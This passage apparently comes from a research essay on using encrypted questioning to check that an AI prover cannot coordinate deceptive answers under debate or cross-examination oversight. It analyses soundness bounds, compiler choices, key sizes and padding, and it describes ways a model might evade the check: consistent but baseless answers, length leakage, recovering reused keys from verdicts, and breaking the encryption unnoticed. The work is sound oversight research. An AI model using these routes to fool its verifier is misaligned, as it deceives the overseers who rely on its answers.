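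(1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 4), (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5), (5, 6).

The verifier accepts if the two answers agree, every answer about step 1 is "distance", and every answer about step 6 is "square". A model that reads both questions can always pass by answering "square" to both if either is about step 6, and "distance" to both otherwise.

Isolated copies must fail on at least one pair, as in the triangle with one red corner. Passing every pair would carry the answer "distance" from step 1 to step 6, where the correct answer is "square". The copies therefore pass at most 8/9 of the time.

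Provers limited only by the no-signalling condition do no better. The distribution of each answer stays the same when the other question changes, so the failure probabilities along the list must add up to at least 1. With ordinary semantic security, one efficient prover that receives both questions under separate keys can therefore pass with probability at most 8/9 plus a negligible amount. If each round uses fresh questions and keys, the false proof would pass all 40 rounds less than 1% of the time.

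This test would be practical because the answers are single words. Some recent systems can mix public and encrypted tokens, so the verifier can encrypt only the questions and leave the proof public. At 94.5 seconds each, 80 questions would take a little over two hours on one H100, plus the time to relate each question to the text of the proof.

The example depends on steps 1 and 6 having a fixed correct answer, which many natural questions lack. If an overseer asks a model why it took some action, many reasons may be acceptable, and the overseer can check only whether two answers fit together. A spooky strategy might then produce answers that fit together without any consistent account behind them, as it does in the colouring test.

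The sequential compiler is safer for such questions because it limits an efficient classical prover to what isolated copies can achieve, even if the test is unsound against no-signalling provers. It also roughly halves the computation, because the model answers only one question under encryption.

### Where ordinary questioning departs from the theorems

In both compilers, the verifier decides by a fixed rule that an efficient algorithm can apply. Answers such as "distance" or "square" are easy to compare, but deciding whether two paragraphs contradict each other requires a human judge or another model. Chen and colleagues make the related point that classical interactive proofs do not carry over directly to AI oversight, because these proofs require a mathematically defined computation and human judgement does not provide one.

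The security proofs could perhaps be adapted by assuming that the encryption withstands an attacker who can consult the judge. This seems plausible, since a human judge's opinions are unlikely to help an attacker solve the lattice problems behind the encryption. It is harder to show that the judge would usually catch isolated copies defending a false claim. Encryption can at best reproduce what isolation achieves, so if isolated copies can fool the judge, a single model answering encrypted questions can too.

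Long answers cause another difficulty. For an encrypted question of n bits and an answer of m bits, the general proof for the sequential compiler needs encryption that withstands attackers of size about 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. *MOAI* (2026) can select the likeliest of Llama-3-8B's 128,256 tokens under encryption in an amortized 2.5 seconds. With a vocabulary of that size, each token carries about 17 bits, so a question of 30 tokens and an answer of 100 come to about 2,200 bits. Yu, Soto and colleagues choose their keys for 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. That would cover only seven tokens, counting the question and answer together. The proof therefore doesn't rule out cheating in longer answers, though this doesn't show that a model could cheat. With a prepared list of 1,000 questions and yes-or-no answers, n + m is only 11.

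Message lengths can also reveal a question, since semantic security covers only messages of equal length. Jayashankar and colleagues exclude input size and the number of generated tokens from their guarantee. The verifier should therefore pad all questions to the same length and request a fixed number of tokens in reply.

The theorems require the verifier to draw its questions without looking at the encrypted answers, so it can't base the next question on the last answer the way a skilled cross-examiner usually does. If it decrypted an answer and quoted it in an unencrypted follow-up, the quote could reveal the encrypted question to the model. The questions may still depend on any unencrypted output the model gave before the test, such as the text of the false proof. Bob's question to an earlier Alice could meet this condition if he based it on the unencrypted part of the debate.

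The secret keys must also stay out of the model's reach. They fit on a small device, which may be easier to guard than the boundary between two large systems. But debate trains its agents on the judge's verdicts, and a prover can use those verdicts to recover a reused key, so the verifier needs fresh keys for every round. Each set includes the public evaluation keys that the server needs. According to Jayashankar and colleagues, these typically take up 10 to 50 gigabytes for machine-learning tasks. The 80 questions about the symbol d would need 0.8 to 4 terabytes of these keys.

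Finally, the model must be unable to break the encryption. This is hardly a concern with fixed weights and an honest operator, because the network never handles a ciphertext. But an agent that controls the computation could search for a weakness, and a model much better than people at mathematics might find one that cryptographers have missed. The verifier might not notice, because the answers would still pass its checks. Unlike encryption that keeps data private, though, this encryption only has to hold until the answers arrive, because a weakness the model discovers later would not help it with questions it has already answered.
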